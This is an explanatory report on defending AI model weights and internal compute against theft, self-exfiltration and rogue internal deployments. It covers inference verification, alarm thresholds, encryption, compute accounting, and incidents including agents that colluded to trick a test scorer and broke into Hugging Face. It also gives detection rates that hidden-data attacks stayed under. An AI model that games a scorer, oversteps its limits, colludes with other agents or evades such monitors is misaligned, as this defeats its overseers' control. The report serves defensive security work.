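Raw weights sent in place of a model's answers would read as gibberish. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed having a language model score how predictable each outgoing text is, so that the developer can hold back the unpredictable ones. Such a filter can make many mistakes and still be useful. If the developer let 1 gigabyte of unchecked text through each day, stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days, or fewer with compression. But the filter would not stop a capable thief, who can hide data in sentences that read naturally, as Rinberg and colleagues pointed out in their paper on inference verification.

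Inference verification is their way of finding such data. For each token, a language model calculates how likely every candidate is, and software picks one using random numbers. A starting value, called the seed, determines those numbers. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer. A thief who controls the inference server has to pick some different tokens to hide data, and these will not match when someone else repeats the calculation.

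The developer records every prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter. A separate, isolated server recomputes a random sample of the answers, and security staff investigate any that differ too much from the logged version. Checking takes fairly little compute, because the server has the whole answer and can check every token at once instead of producing them one by one. A small sample is enough. One terabyte of text a day is 500 million answers of 2 kilobytes each. If one answer in a hundred contains hidden data, a random sample of one in 5,000 will include about 1,000 of them a day.

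Even honest answers do not match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can decide which one is chosen. In the tests, this left the choice open at about 2 per cent of tokens, and a thief can hide data in these near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues counted how many tokens the checker would accept at each position. A thief can send nothing where only one token is acceptable, and at most one bit where two are. The total is an upper limit on hidden data, whatever method the thief uses to hide it.

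The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real users. For the largest model, the limit came to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. With one terabyte of weights and one terabyte of text a day, this limit lengthens the theft from about 1 day to more than 200. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another, a hundredfold difference in how many false alarms security staff would have to check.

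The 0.5 per cent limit assumes that the thief can collect every answer the service sends. In practice, a thief gets only the data hidden in answers they can read. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could control at most 0.2 per cent of a service's daily users before the developer noticed. If both limits hold, a service that sends one terabyte of text a day leaks at most 10 megabytes a day to the thief, and 100 gigabytes of shrunken weights would take 10,000 days to steal. However, the 0.2 per cent figure is a guess, and a thief who can intercept other people's traffic does not need accounts.

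Inference verification also works only if the thief has not taken over the checking server or the log, cannot predict which answers the developer will check, and has no other way to send signals, such as the timing of messages. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude attacks in which a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour, so the method can miss self-exfiltration. If an agent that can read its own weights file copied pieces of it into its answers, the checking server would repeat the calculation and find nothing wrong, because the model really did generate those tokens. The egress limit would still slow the agent down, but the developer would need a content filter or a human reader to notice the copying.

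### An alarm that rarely goes off by mistake

Rinberg and colleagues scored individual tokens and left developers to decide when the scores justify an alarm. That decision is hard because a service that checks thousands of answers a day will keep finding odd tokens by chance, and staff who get false alarms every day will soon stop taking them seriously. But if the service reacts only to extreme cases, a patient thief can stay below the threshold indefinitely.

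In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, described an alarm with at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off by mistake, however long it runs. The developer first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch that is not a near-tie, and sets a cautious upper estimate, *q*. The alarm program keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

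1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not. The number *λ* sets how strongly the program reacts, and it depends only on earlier answers. As long as the answers are honest, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 1 in 200 for the possibility that *q* is too low brings the total to 1 per cent. The program keeps seven such scores, for mismatches that are increasingly hard to explain by rounding, and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200.

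The guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of user requests stay the same as when the developer measured *q*. After a significant change, the developer has to measure *q* again.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the alarm on four open models with simulated runs of 250 answers. If the thief did not know the seed, the alarm went off in every run, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it never went off for honest traffic. They also tried a simple rule based on Rinberg and colleagues' token scores, which sounds the alarm at the first token rated dangerous. That rule missed all of these thefts and gave false alarms in nearly every honest run. (Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using their scores in this way.)

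A thief who knows the seed is much harder to detect, because such a thief can restrict the hidden data to near-ties:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Runs in which the alarm went off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

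The two models at the bottom of the table use only part of their weights for each token. Their honest answers contained more mismatches of the suspicious kind, which makes a thief harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that the design may not be the cause, since the four models also differ in other ways.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think that the rates of hidden data the alarm missed could be low enough to slow the theft of a whole model. This depends on how much text the service sends. A service that sends one terabyte of text a day sends about 500 billion tokens. At 0.03 hidden bits per token, those tokens could carry 1.9 gigabytes a day, enough to leak 100 gigabytes of compressed weights in 53 days. A real theft would probably take much longer, because this calculation assumes that the thief hides data in every answer and can collect every answer. But a developer should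 do this calculation for its own traffic before treating the missed rates as harmless.

A large service sends 250 answers in well under a second, so an alarm that ran for longer might detect more, but only if the thief makes suspicious mismatches more common than *q*. The experiment used 125 honest answers to set *q*. With so few, the formula gives about 5.6 per cent even for a kind of mismatch that never occurred among them. A developer could lower *q* considerably by using many thousands of honest answers. Nobody has published a test of these checks on a full-size commercial model.

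### What a cap does not stop

The calculations so far cover servers that send text to customers. Research is much harder to fit under a cap, because researchers regularly move whole models, unfinished versions and large data sets between machines. Greenblatt suggested placing researchers' computers in an intermediate zone next to the data centre, where large files can move between machines but a cap limits what leaves. He also suggested training models at a separate site with an even stricter cap and carrying the finished weights to the inference site by hand. Both arrangements restrict how researchers work, and the outer cap doesn't stop people inside the zone from copying a model to another machine there.

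A cap on how fast data can leave one site does not protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere, so backups, rented cloud servers and test machines each need their own limits.

Some services send much more than text. Brown and colleagues estimated the daily traffic per user for several kinds of service. They assumed a model with 3.6 terabytes of weights, a thief with 200,000 accounts, and hidden data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Their estimates give the following times:

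| What each user receives in a day | Data per user | *T* with no compression | *T* with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

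The researchers did not demonstrate 32-fold compression without a clear loss of quality, but video is a problem even without that compression. A developer can keep the language model behind a tight cap and have it send short instructions to separate image, speech and video models outside the cap. This does not work if the model that needs protection produces the video itself.

A thief can also carry the weights out physically, since a terabyte fits on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. To prevent this, Greenblatt proposed a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where equipment goes in but never comes out, staff work in groups of five who watch one another, and guards search everyone who leaves. He admitted that a determined thief might still get something past the guards. But sending a person into the building is far riskier for an attacker than working from a computer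 abroad.

Finally, a cap does little to protect small secrets. Many companies run a public model with a private add-on, trained on their own data, that may be only 100 megabytes. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers a team that sends out 1 gigabyte a day. With a cap at that level, the add-on could leave in 2.4 hours. Compressing the team's normal traffic tenfold would allow a cap one-tenth as high, but the add-on could still leave in a day. Passwords, source code and the algorithmic insights behind a model can be smaller still, and some would fit in a single answer. A cap also has no effect on distillation or a rogue internal deployment, since neither moves the weights out.

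## Controlling who and what can use the company's own computers

An egress limit does not stop a rogue internal deployment, but the deployment has to run on the developer's own machines. The developer can therefore control which programs start on them, which accounts may use them and for how long. These controls also hinder theft, since a thief usually has to get into one of these machines first.

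The order of the steps matters because a company cannot secure model copies it does not know about, and it can recognise unapproved computing only if it has recorded what it approved.

| Step | What it stops | Whom it works against | Daily cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every copy of the weights | Theft or use of forgotten copies | Outsiders, employees and models, but only by showing what needs protecting | Registering saved versions; keeping none on laptops |
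| Encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved software | Reading or running a copied file | Outsiders, administrators, and models that get hold of the file | Harder debugging; new software has to wait |
| Have two people approve each new way of running a model | An unapproved service started from one account | Employees, and outsiders or models acting through one account | Waiting for a colleague |
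| Give each agent its own identity and few permissions | Access to data and machines outside the task | Models, and outsiders who take over an agent | Agents that stop and ask for access |
| Tie each job to a named owner | Anonymous and abandoned jobs | Employees and models | A short form; renewing long jobs |
| Compare chip-hours used with chip-hours approved | Large unapproved use | Anyone who uses many chips | Explaining differences |
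| Keep a tested way to revoke access and stop jobs | Continued use after discovery | Outsiders, employees and models | Drills and occasional interruptions |

### Finding and locking the weights

RAND described gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls. A separate RAND list of controls includes a central inventory of models and regular checks of each file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so the checks reveal tampering. They can also identify a renamed copy but not a compressed or retrained version, so staff also have to look for very large files that nobody can explain.

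During training, engineers save copies of the unfinished model at intervals so that they do not lose the whole run if it crashes. A hypothetical 90-day run that saves a copy every six hours leaves 360 complete copies unless someone deletes the old ones. The regular backups on RAND's list add more. A useful inventory therefore records where each copy is, who may use it and when to delete it.

Encryption makes the listed copies useless to anyone without the key. But chips cannot run a large model at a practical speed while its weights are encrypted, so some program has to receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to make sure that it is the right program. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.)

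1. A server fetches the encrypted weights and starts a loading program in a protected area of its hardware.
2. The hardware calculates fingerprints of that program and the software beneath it, and signs them with a secret that only the hardware holds. The signed statement is an attestation.
3. The program sends the attestation to a separate key service, together with a new public key of its own.
4. The key service compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this program can open it.
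5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and begins to answer requests.

In confidential computing, the hardware hides data in use even from the people who operate the machine. An administrator with full control of the server, or an outsider with the administrator's password, sees only encrypted weights. An agent that copies the weights cannot run them with a program it has written itself, because the key service releases the decryption key only to approved programs.

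The key service is then the weak point. A cloud company's service is the most convenient, but someone who takes over the developer's administrator account there can edit the list and approve their own program. Running the service on the developer's machine avoids this, but the developer has to build it securely. RAND's two highest security levels require the key to stay inside the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the service disconnected except when an approved server needs it.

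For researchers, the main drawback is inconvenience. The protected area disables the tools programmers use to pause a program and inspect it. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues forbids interactive coding on machines that hold the weights and requires all code to pass testing and be signed before it runs there. These restrictions are a minor nuisance for someone who only sends the model questions, but a serious one for someone who studies its internal workings and wants to try a new measurement every few minutes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design also covers only finished models. If training takes place outside protected hardware, readable weights exist there until someone encrypts them and destroys the originals.

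### What the NEAR AI breach showed

NEAR AI sells access to openly available models, which it runs with confidential computing so that customers don't have to trust the company with their prompts. In November 2026 an attacker broke into one of its inference servers through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have watched the server process requests on 8 November, including requests in confidential mode. The attacker also used the server to reach other systems, downloaded the account details of about 100 users, and obtained chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents.

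Confidential computing did not prevent this because the attacker's code ran inside the protected area. Attestation proves which software is running, but doesn't show that the software is free of flaws. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that a function for updating the weights could turn incoming data into running code. The function should have required an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let an outside request reach the function.

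The company's code was public, and as early as August, reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had noted that the control functions needed no password. But they missed the two flaws that made this dangerous. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that such services share, and it covered a single component. He also describes a breach at another provider, Phala, where the server had been left in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection.

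NEAR AI's models were public, so there were no secret weights to steal. At a company that keeps its weights secret, an attacker running code in the same place could presumably have read the weights too, because the program has to decrypt them there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had warned of this in 2025 and advised developers to bring as little outside code as possible into the protected area. A small loading program that rarely changes is much easier to check than a full-featured one, but it may run the model more slowly or support fewer kinds of experiment.

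### Approving new ways of running a model

The list of approved software protects the weights only if no single person can add to it. From SL3 upwards, RAND's security levels include approval by several people. For operations on the weights, Thiergart and colleagues require two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They suggest enforcing this with cryptography, which would be harder to ignore than a written rule, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person's part works alone.

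Requiring a second person each time a researcher queries the model would bring work to a halt, so it makes more sense for the developer to require one only for changes that create a new way of using the weights, such as approving a new serving program, starting a large internal service, or letting agents use a model that only people could use before. Suppose a company makes 20 such changes a day and each takes a reviewer half an hour. (These numbers are also invented.) Reviews would then take ten hours of skilled work a day, and the people waiting for an answer may lose more time than that.

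Requiring two approvals protects against a dishonest employee, a stolen password or an agent acting through one account, provided that at least one approver is a person who understands the request. It does not help if the two approvers conspire or if the second approves everything unread. NIST's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also warns that requiring two approvals can be risky where safety depends on an immediate response. A sensible arrangement is to require two people to start a new service but only one to stop it.

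RAND's experts did not all agree that access to the weights should be limited to a few dozen people, but RAND thought that software that only lets people query the model could ease the conflict. The second approval would then apply to changes to that software, so most researchers would rarely need one.

### Identities and permissions for agents

If a thousand agents share one account, staff cannot tell from the log which agent opened a file, and they cannot cut off one agent without cutting off all of them. Giving each agent a separate identity lets staff trace an action to a particular agent and to the person who started it.

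An agent's permissions should match its task. One that analyses test results might be allowed to read one folder, write to another and use ten chips for six hours, after which its access expires. If it starts a second agent, the two should share the original budget. Otherwise, a chain of agents, each with a new budget, could use far more than was approved.

In practice, people often grant more access than a task needs. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes an Amazon service in which agents run code in isolation. The service needs a role (a set of permissions) to reach a customer's stored data, and a simple oversight can give it a role that opens far more data than the agent needs. A security specialist quoted in the article advised customers to list every running instance and check that each role follows the principle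 of least privilege, granting only what the task requires.

Securing old agents matters as much as securing new ones. The 18 agents in the NEAR AI breach were on a legacy system outside the confidential computing environment. The attacker also found two customers' access keys in logs. Keys that expire within hours are much less useful to someone who finds them in an old log, but the company then needs a reliable way to issue new ones.

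Narrow permissions protect against both a misbehaving model and an outsider who has taken control of an agent. But they regularly interrupt work, because an agent that needs access to a file overnight has to wait until someone grants it. Teams will be tempted to give broad access in advance, especially when they are in a hurry. Some tasks do need broad access. An agent that manages experiments has to be able to start jobs on many chips, so the developer needs a separate check on what those chips are doing.

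### Accounting for every chip

The check begins with the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. It can refuse any job unless it has a named person as its owner, a purpose, a limit on chips and an end date. If an agent submits the job, the owner is the person responsible for the agent. When an owner leaves the company, someone else has to take over the job or it stops.

Companies probably have most of the necessary records already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says leading developers probably track their computing use meticulously to control costs and plan ahead. Sorting that use into categories is harder, because a job's owner chooses its label, such as "evaluation", and the label may not match what the job does.

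Compute accounting compares the chips' total use with the uses that people have declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes it for checking whether a country is keeping an agreement. If declared uses explain nearly all the chip-hours, there is no room for a large undeclared project. A company can apply the same idea to itself, and has the advantage of owning both the chips and the scheduler. But an unapproved copy of a finished model could be harder to find this way than a country's secret training run, because the copy may need only a few chips, while the training run would need thousands.

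Take an illustrative company with 100,000 chips running all day, or 2.4 million chip-hours. If its accounts leave 0.5 per cent unexplained, that is 12,000 chip-hours a day, as much as 500 chips can supply. A model that needs eight chips could run about 60 copies on them. The smallest unexplained share that would reveal *n* copies is

*u* = (*n* × *c*) / *N*

where *c* is the number of chips that each copy needs and *N* is the total number of chips. The accounts have to be more accurate than *u*, or the copies will be lost among ordinary errors.

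| Unapproved copies | Chips in use | Share of 100,000 chips | Share of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 80 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 60 | 480 | 0.48% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 800 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 8% | 80% |

Usage records accurate to 1 per cent would reveal a thousand copies of a model on the larger system but miss a hundred. Even one copy can do a lot of work, because it can answer requests from many agents at once.

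The company can do better by keeping separate accounts for smaller groups of chips. Suppose it divides the 100,000 chips into 100 groups of 1,000. The error in each group would be larger than 0.5 per cent, because more of the errors cancel out in the company-wide total. If the errors are random and independent, an error of 500 chips in the total corresponds to about 50 in each group, enough for six copies. A check by group would still detect seven or eight copies running in the same group, which a company-wide check would miss.

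Averaging over time helps in a similar way. If the company-wide error of 500 chips varies at random from day to day, the error in a 30-day average is about 90 chips, enough to run 11 copies. But this takes a month, and it doesn't reduce errors that recur every day, such as a meter that always counts some idle chips as busy.

Unexplained computer use is easier to spot if the company counts chip-hours rather than calculations. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that officially took 10²⁵ calculations, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Counting calculations would leave a third of the work unexplained. Counting chip-hours avoids this because the total includes the time spent on repeats. But staff can't tell from chip-hours whether a job did what its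 owner declared, so they also have to rerun parts of some jobs and compare the results.

The developer also has to prevent anyone from altering the records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that hardware issue a receipt for each piece of work. Together, the receipts can show what a set of chips was not used for. Until such hardware is common, the developer can take readings from the machines independently of the scheduler and keep them on a system that neither the job owners nor their agents can change.

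Compute accounting misses unapproved requests that agents send to an approved service, because no extra copy of the model is running and the chip-hours look normal. To catch these requests, the service has to record which identity made each one and compare each identity's use with its budget. Most of this can happen automatically, so researchers mainly notice it when a job exceeds its limit or someone asks them to explain a discrepancy.

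### Revoking access and stopping jobs

NEAR AI's response shows roughly what a company has to be able to do. The company revoked all active sessions and administrators' credentials, replaced all agents' access tokens, took one product offline and repaired SGLang on every inference server. The Block reports that NEAR AI also paused its cloud service during the investigation. The company later replaced all remaining credentials. It published its report on 9 November, one day after the date when it thought the attacker might have seen requests.

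A developer of secret models would have to do more than withdraw the key to the weights. That prevents new servers from starting, but a server that has already decrypted the weights will keep running. Staff therefore have to stop the job, or turn off the machine if they no longer trust its software. They also have to cancel the credentials that started the job, because an automatic system may otherwise restart it. They need to save the logs first if that causes no dangerous delay, since restarting a machine can destroy evidence.

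Stopping everything is expensive, so people hesitate to do it. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two hours costs $500,000, and training jobs also lose any work done since their last saved version. Stopping one agent, one owner's jobs or one group of chips costs much less, and the identities and job records from the earlier steps make this possible. Staff still need the power to stop everything when they cannot tell how far a problem has spread.

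Regular drills show how long a shutdown takes. The relevant time runs from the first alarm until the last unapproved job ends, including the time it takes to reach someone with authority. Drills also reveal practical problems, such as an emergency account that depends on the system it is supposed to shut down. A shutdown works against an outsider, an employee or a model, but only if someone has noticed the unapproved use.

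### Why internal use escapes rules written for public release

All seven steps are voluntary unless a law or contract requires a developer to take them. Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The Apollo Research study *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, even though companies will use their most advanced systems internally first.

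Rules for AI products usually take effect when a company offers a product to the public. The release also gives the company a deadline for its tests and lets the public see the result. A model kept inside the company doesn't go through this step. It may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to the company's code and computers, and researchers may already be using it to build its successor. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some models internal permanently, because a company may gain more from speeding up its own research than from selling access.

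Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. Regulators who read the term broadly could therefore apply some existing rules to internal models. But companies can argue for a narrower reading, and officials cannot ask whether the rules apply to a model they do not know exists.

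Rules in other industries can apply before a product is sold. Stix and colleagues found that rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides included limits on access and use within an organisation. They recommend that AI companies extend their safety policies to internal use and test models for deceptive behaviour before that use begins. They also recommend setting levels of access according to need, appointing a team to run the controls and a board to supervise internal deployment, and drawing up emergency plans with governments. Before using a model internally, the company would describe its abilities and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies.

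Such a board could overrule a research team that was rushing, but its members would still work within the company whose decisions they judged. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models internally, and that no public evidence shows whether companies use them carelessly. An outside inspector could check a company's inventories, approval records and chip accounts.

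A rule for internal use also needs a starting point in place of the release date. It could start when the company first releases a model's key for work outside the team that trained it, an event the key service already records. This starting point is imperfect because developers run unfinished models throughout training to check their progress. Applying the rule only to the finished model would miss those runs, but applying it to every saved version would require hundreds of reviews for a single model.

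## Checking whether internal controls hold

Controls on internal computing can look sound as designed and still fail against a capable agent or a determined criminal. Until 2026, outsiders had very little evidence of whether these controls worked. Since then, METR has examined how four leading companies use AI internally, and break-ins involving OpenAI and Fireworks AI have exposed some of the gaps.

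### METR's assessment of four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored agents and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. Because the assessment covered each company's internal use of AI over a period rather than a single product, METR can repeat it without waiting for a release.

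METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. On means, its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On motive, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

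The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read this reasoning had a good chance of noticing a plan to misbehave. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

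METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on the company already being suspicious.

METR reports that any company could leave the exercise without public notice before it had approved any of its information for publication, so readers cannot tell whether others started and dropped out. Companies could also redact confidential details, and METR disclosed this only where it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and says that this affected its choices.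 Such pressures would tend to make a report too favourable to the companies, so they give little reason to doubt that small rogue deployments were plausible, but some reason for caution about how easily the companies could have stopped them.

METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. It had published no repeat by late November. Its autumn reviews were narrower:

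- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more confidential data, but dealt with AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.
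- A pilot study at OpenAI found that between 75 and 94 per cent of internal agent traffic on its stronger models was subject to monitoring, according to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, which cites Reuters.

None of these reviews replaces the spring assessment, whose conclusion about what agents could not do is quickly becoming outdated. In November, METR researchers reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

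### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in with reduced safeguards, to find out the most its models could do. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports METR and Redwood Research's finding that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

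The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several clusters. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

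The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how often the company came close to stopping the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at about this time, but the tests and training continued |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on an internal service | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to a hacking test and let the test run |
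| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | Staff followed up an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | None reported | Staff shut down the family of models mainly responsible, including a leftover version found on 29 July |

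Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's AI-assisted alarm system connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took three more days to discover that the intruders were its own agents.

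Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained attack code, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. A company that expects to investigate an incident quickly should check beforehand that its AI tools won't block this kind of evidence.

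OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight from the same incident, so the claim is weaker evidence than catching a new incident would be. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran the tests with the instructions and software from its public products, which it had not used in the original internal test.

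OpenAI has since made such monitoring compulsory for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The rule applies whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI also paused some training. It is separating risky work more strictly from the internet and from other internal systems, and is building tools that can halt all tests of a given type at once. The most serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and changed its alarms so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes, including at weekends.

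Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out the early warnings and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. METR has since urged companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

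The incident fits METR's spring assessment fairly well. The agents overstepped their limits to get through a hard test, and OpenAI could stop them once it tried. They were also easy to notice, because they crashed a service and, Greenblatt reports, rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Agents that wanted to stay hidden might have gone unnoticed for longer, so the dates in the table may overstate how quickly a company would find such agents.

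### Criminals on Fireworks AI's machines

People can exploit the same weakness. On 23 October 2026, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted research and development machines for Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and run an unauthorised workload, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The attackers obtained internal data, billing records, data sets and other AI-related data. It was the company's second breach that month.

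At both Fireworks and OpenAI, unapproved activity took place on machines meant for research, where companies tend to allow more freedom than on the systems that serve customers. OpenAI's staff started the tests, and the agents then did things nobody had approved, whereas at Fireworks the workload itself was unapproved. A scheduler that refuses jobs without a named owner might have stopped the Fireworks workload, if the intruder had to go through the scheduler. It would have let OpenAI's tests run, because they had an owner and a purpose.

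Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, first heard of the incident on 2 November. It learned only on 6 November, 13 days after the workload ran, that the attackers might have obtained its customers' data.

Fireworks connects its breaches with a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. Google's security researchers found cases in which fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and some victims' bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Charges of this size are obvious to an ordinary business, but less so to an AI developer. At the hypothetical price of $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier, $100,000 buys 40,000 chip-hours, or about 1.7 per cent of a day's use of 100,000 chips. A developer could detect that loss if its accounts were accurate to 1 per cent, but not if they were accurate only to 3 per cent.

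### Whether a model could survive outside

A model that escapes to outside computers needs skills that a rogue internal deployment doesn't. *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures these skills with 20 tests made up of 65 tasks. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing a working copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running and out of human control.

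The first results, from the second quarter of 2025, covered seven models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 tests, and on the hardest versions of nine. The models were good at using computing providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency payments, but they failed identity checks like those banks use and struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

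The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models over time on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and two models had passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. Models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing and maintaining copies of themselves. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being asked.

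Failing the tests is better evidence that a model cannot escape than passing them is that it can. A model that cannot do the parts probably cannot do the whole, but a real escape would require it to do them in sequence, undetected, against real companies instead of simulated ones. If an escape took four steps and the model had an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 75 per cent. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a failure may alert the defenders, but a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring when a company runs thousands of agents.

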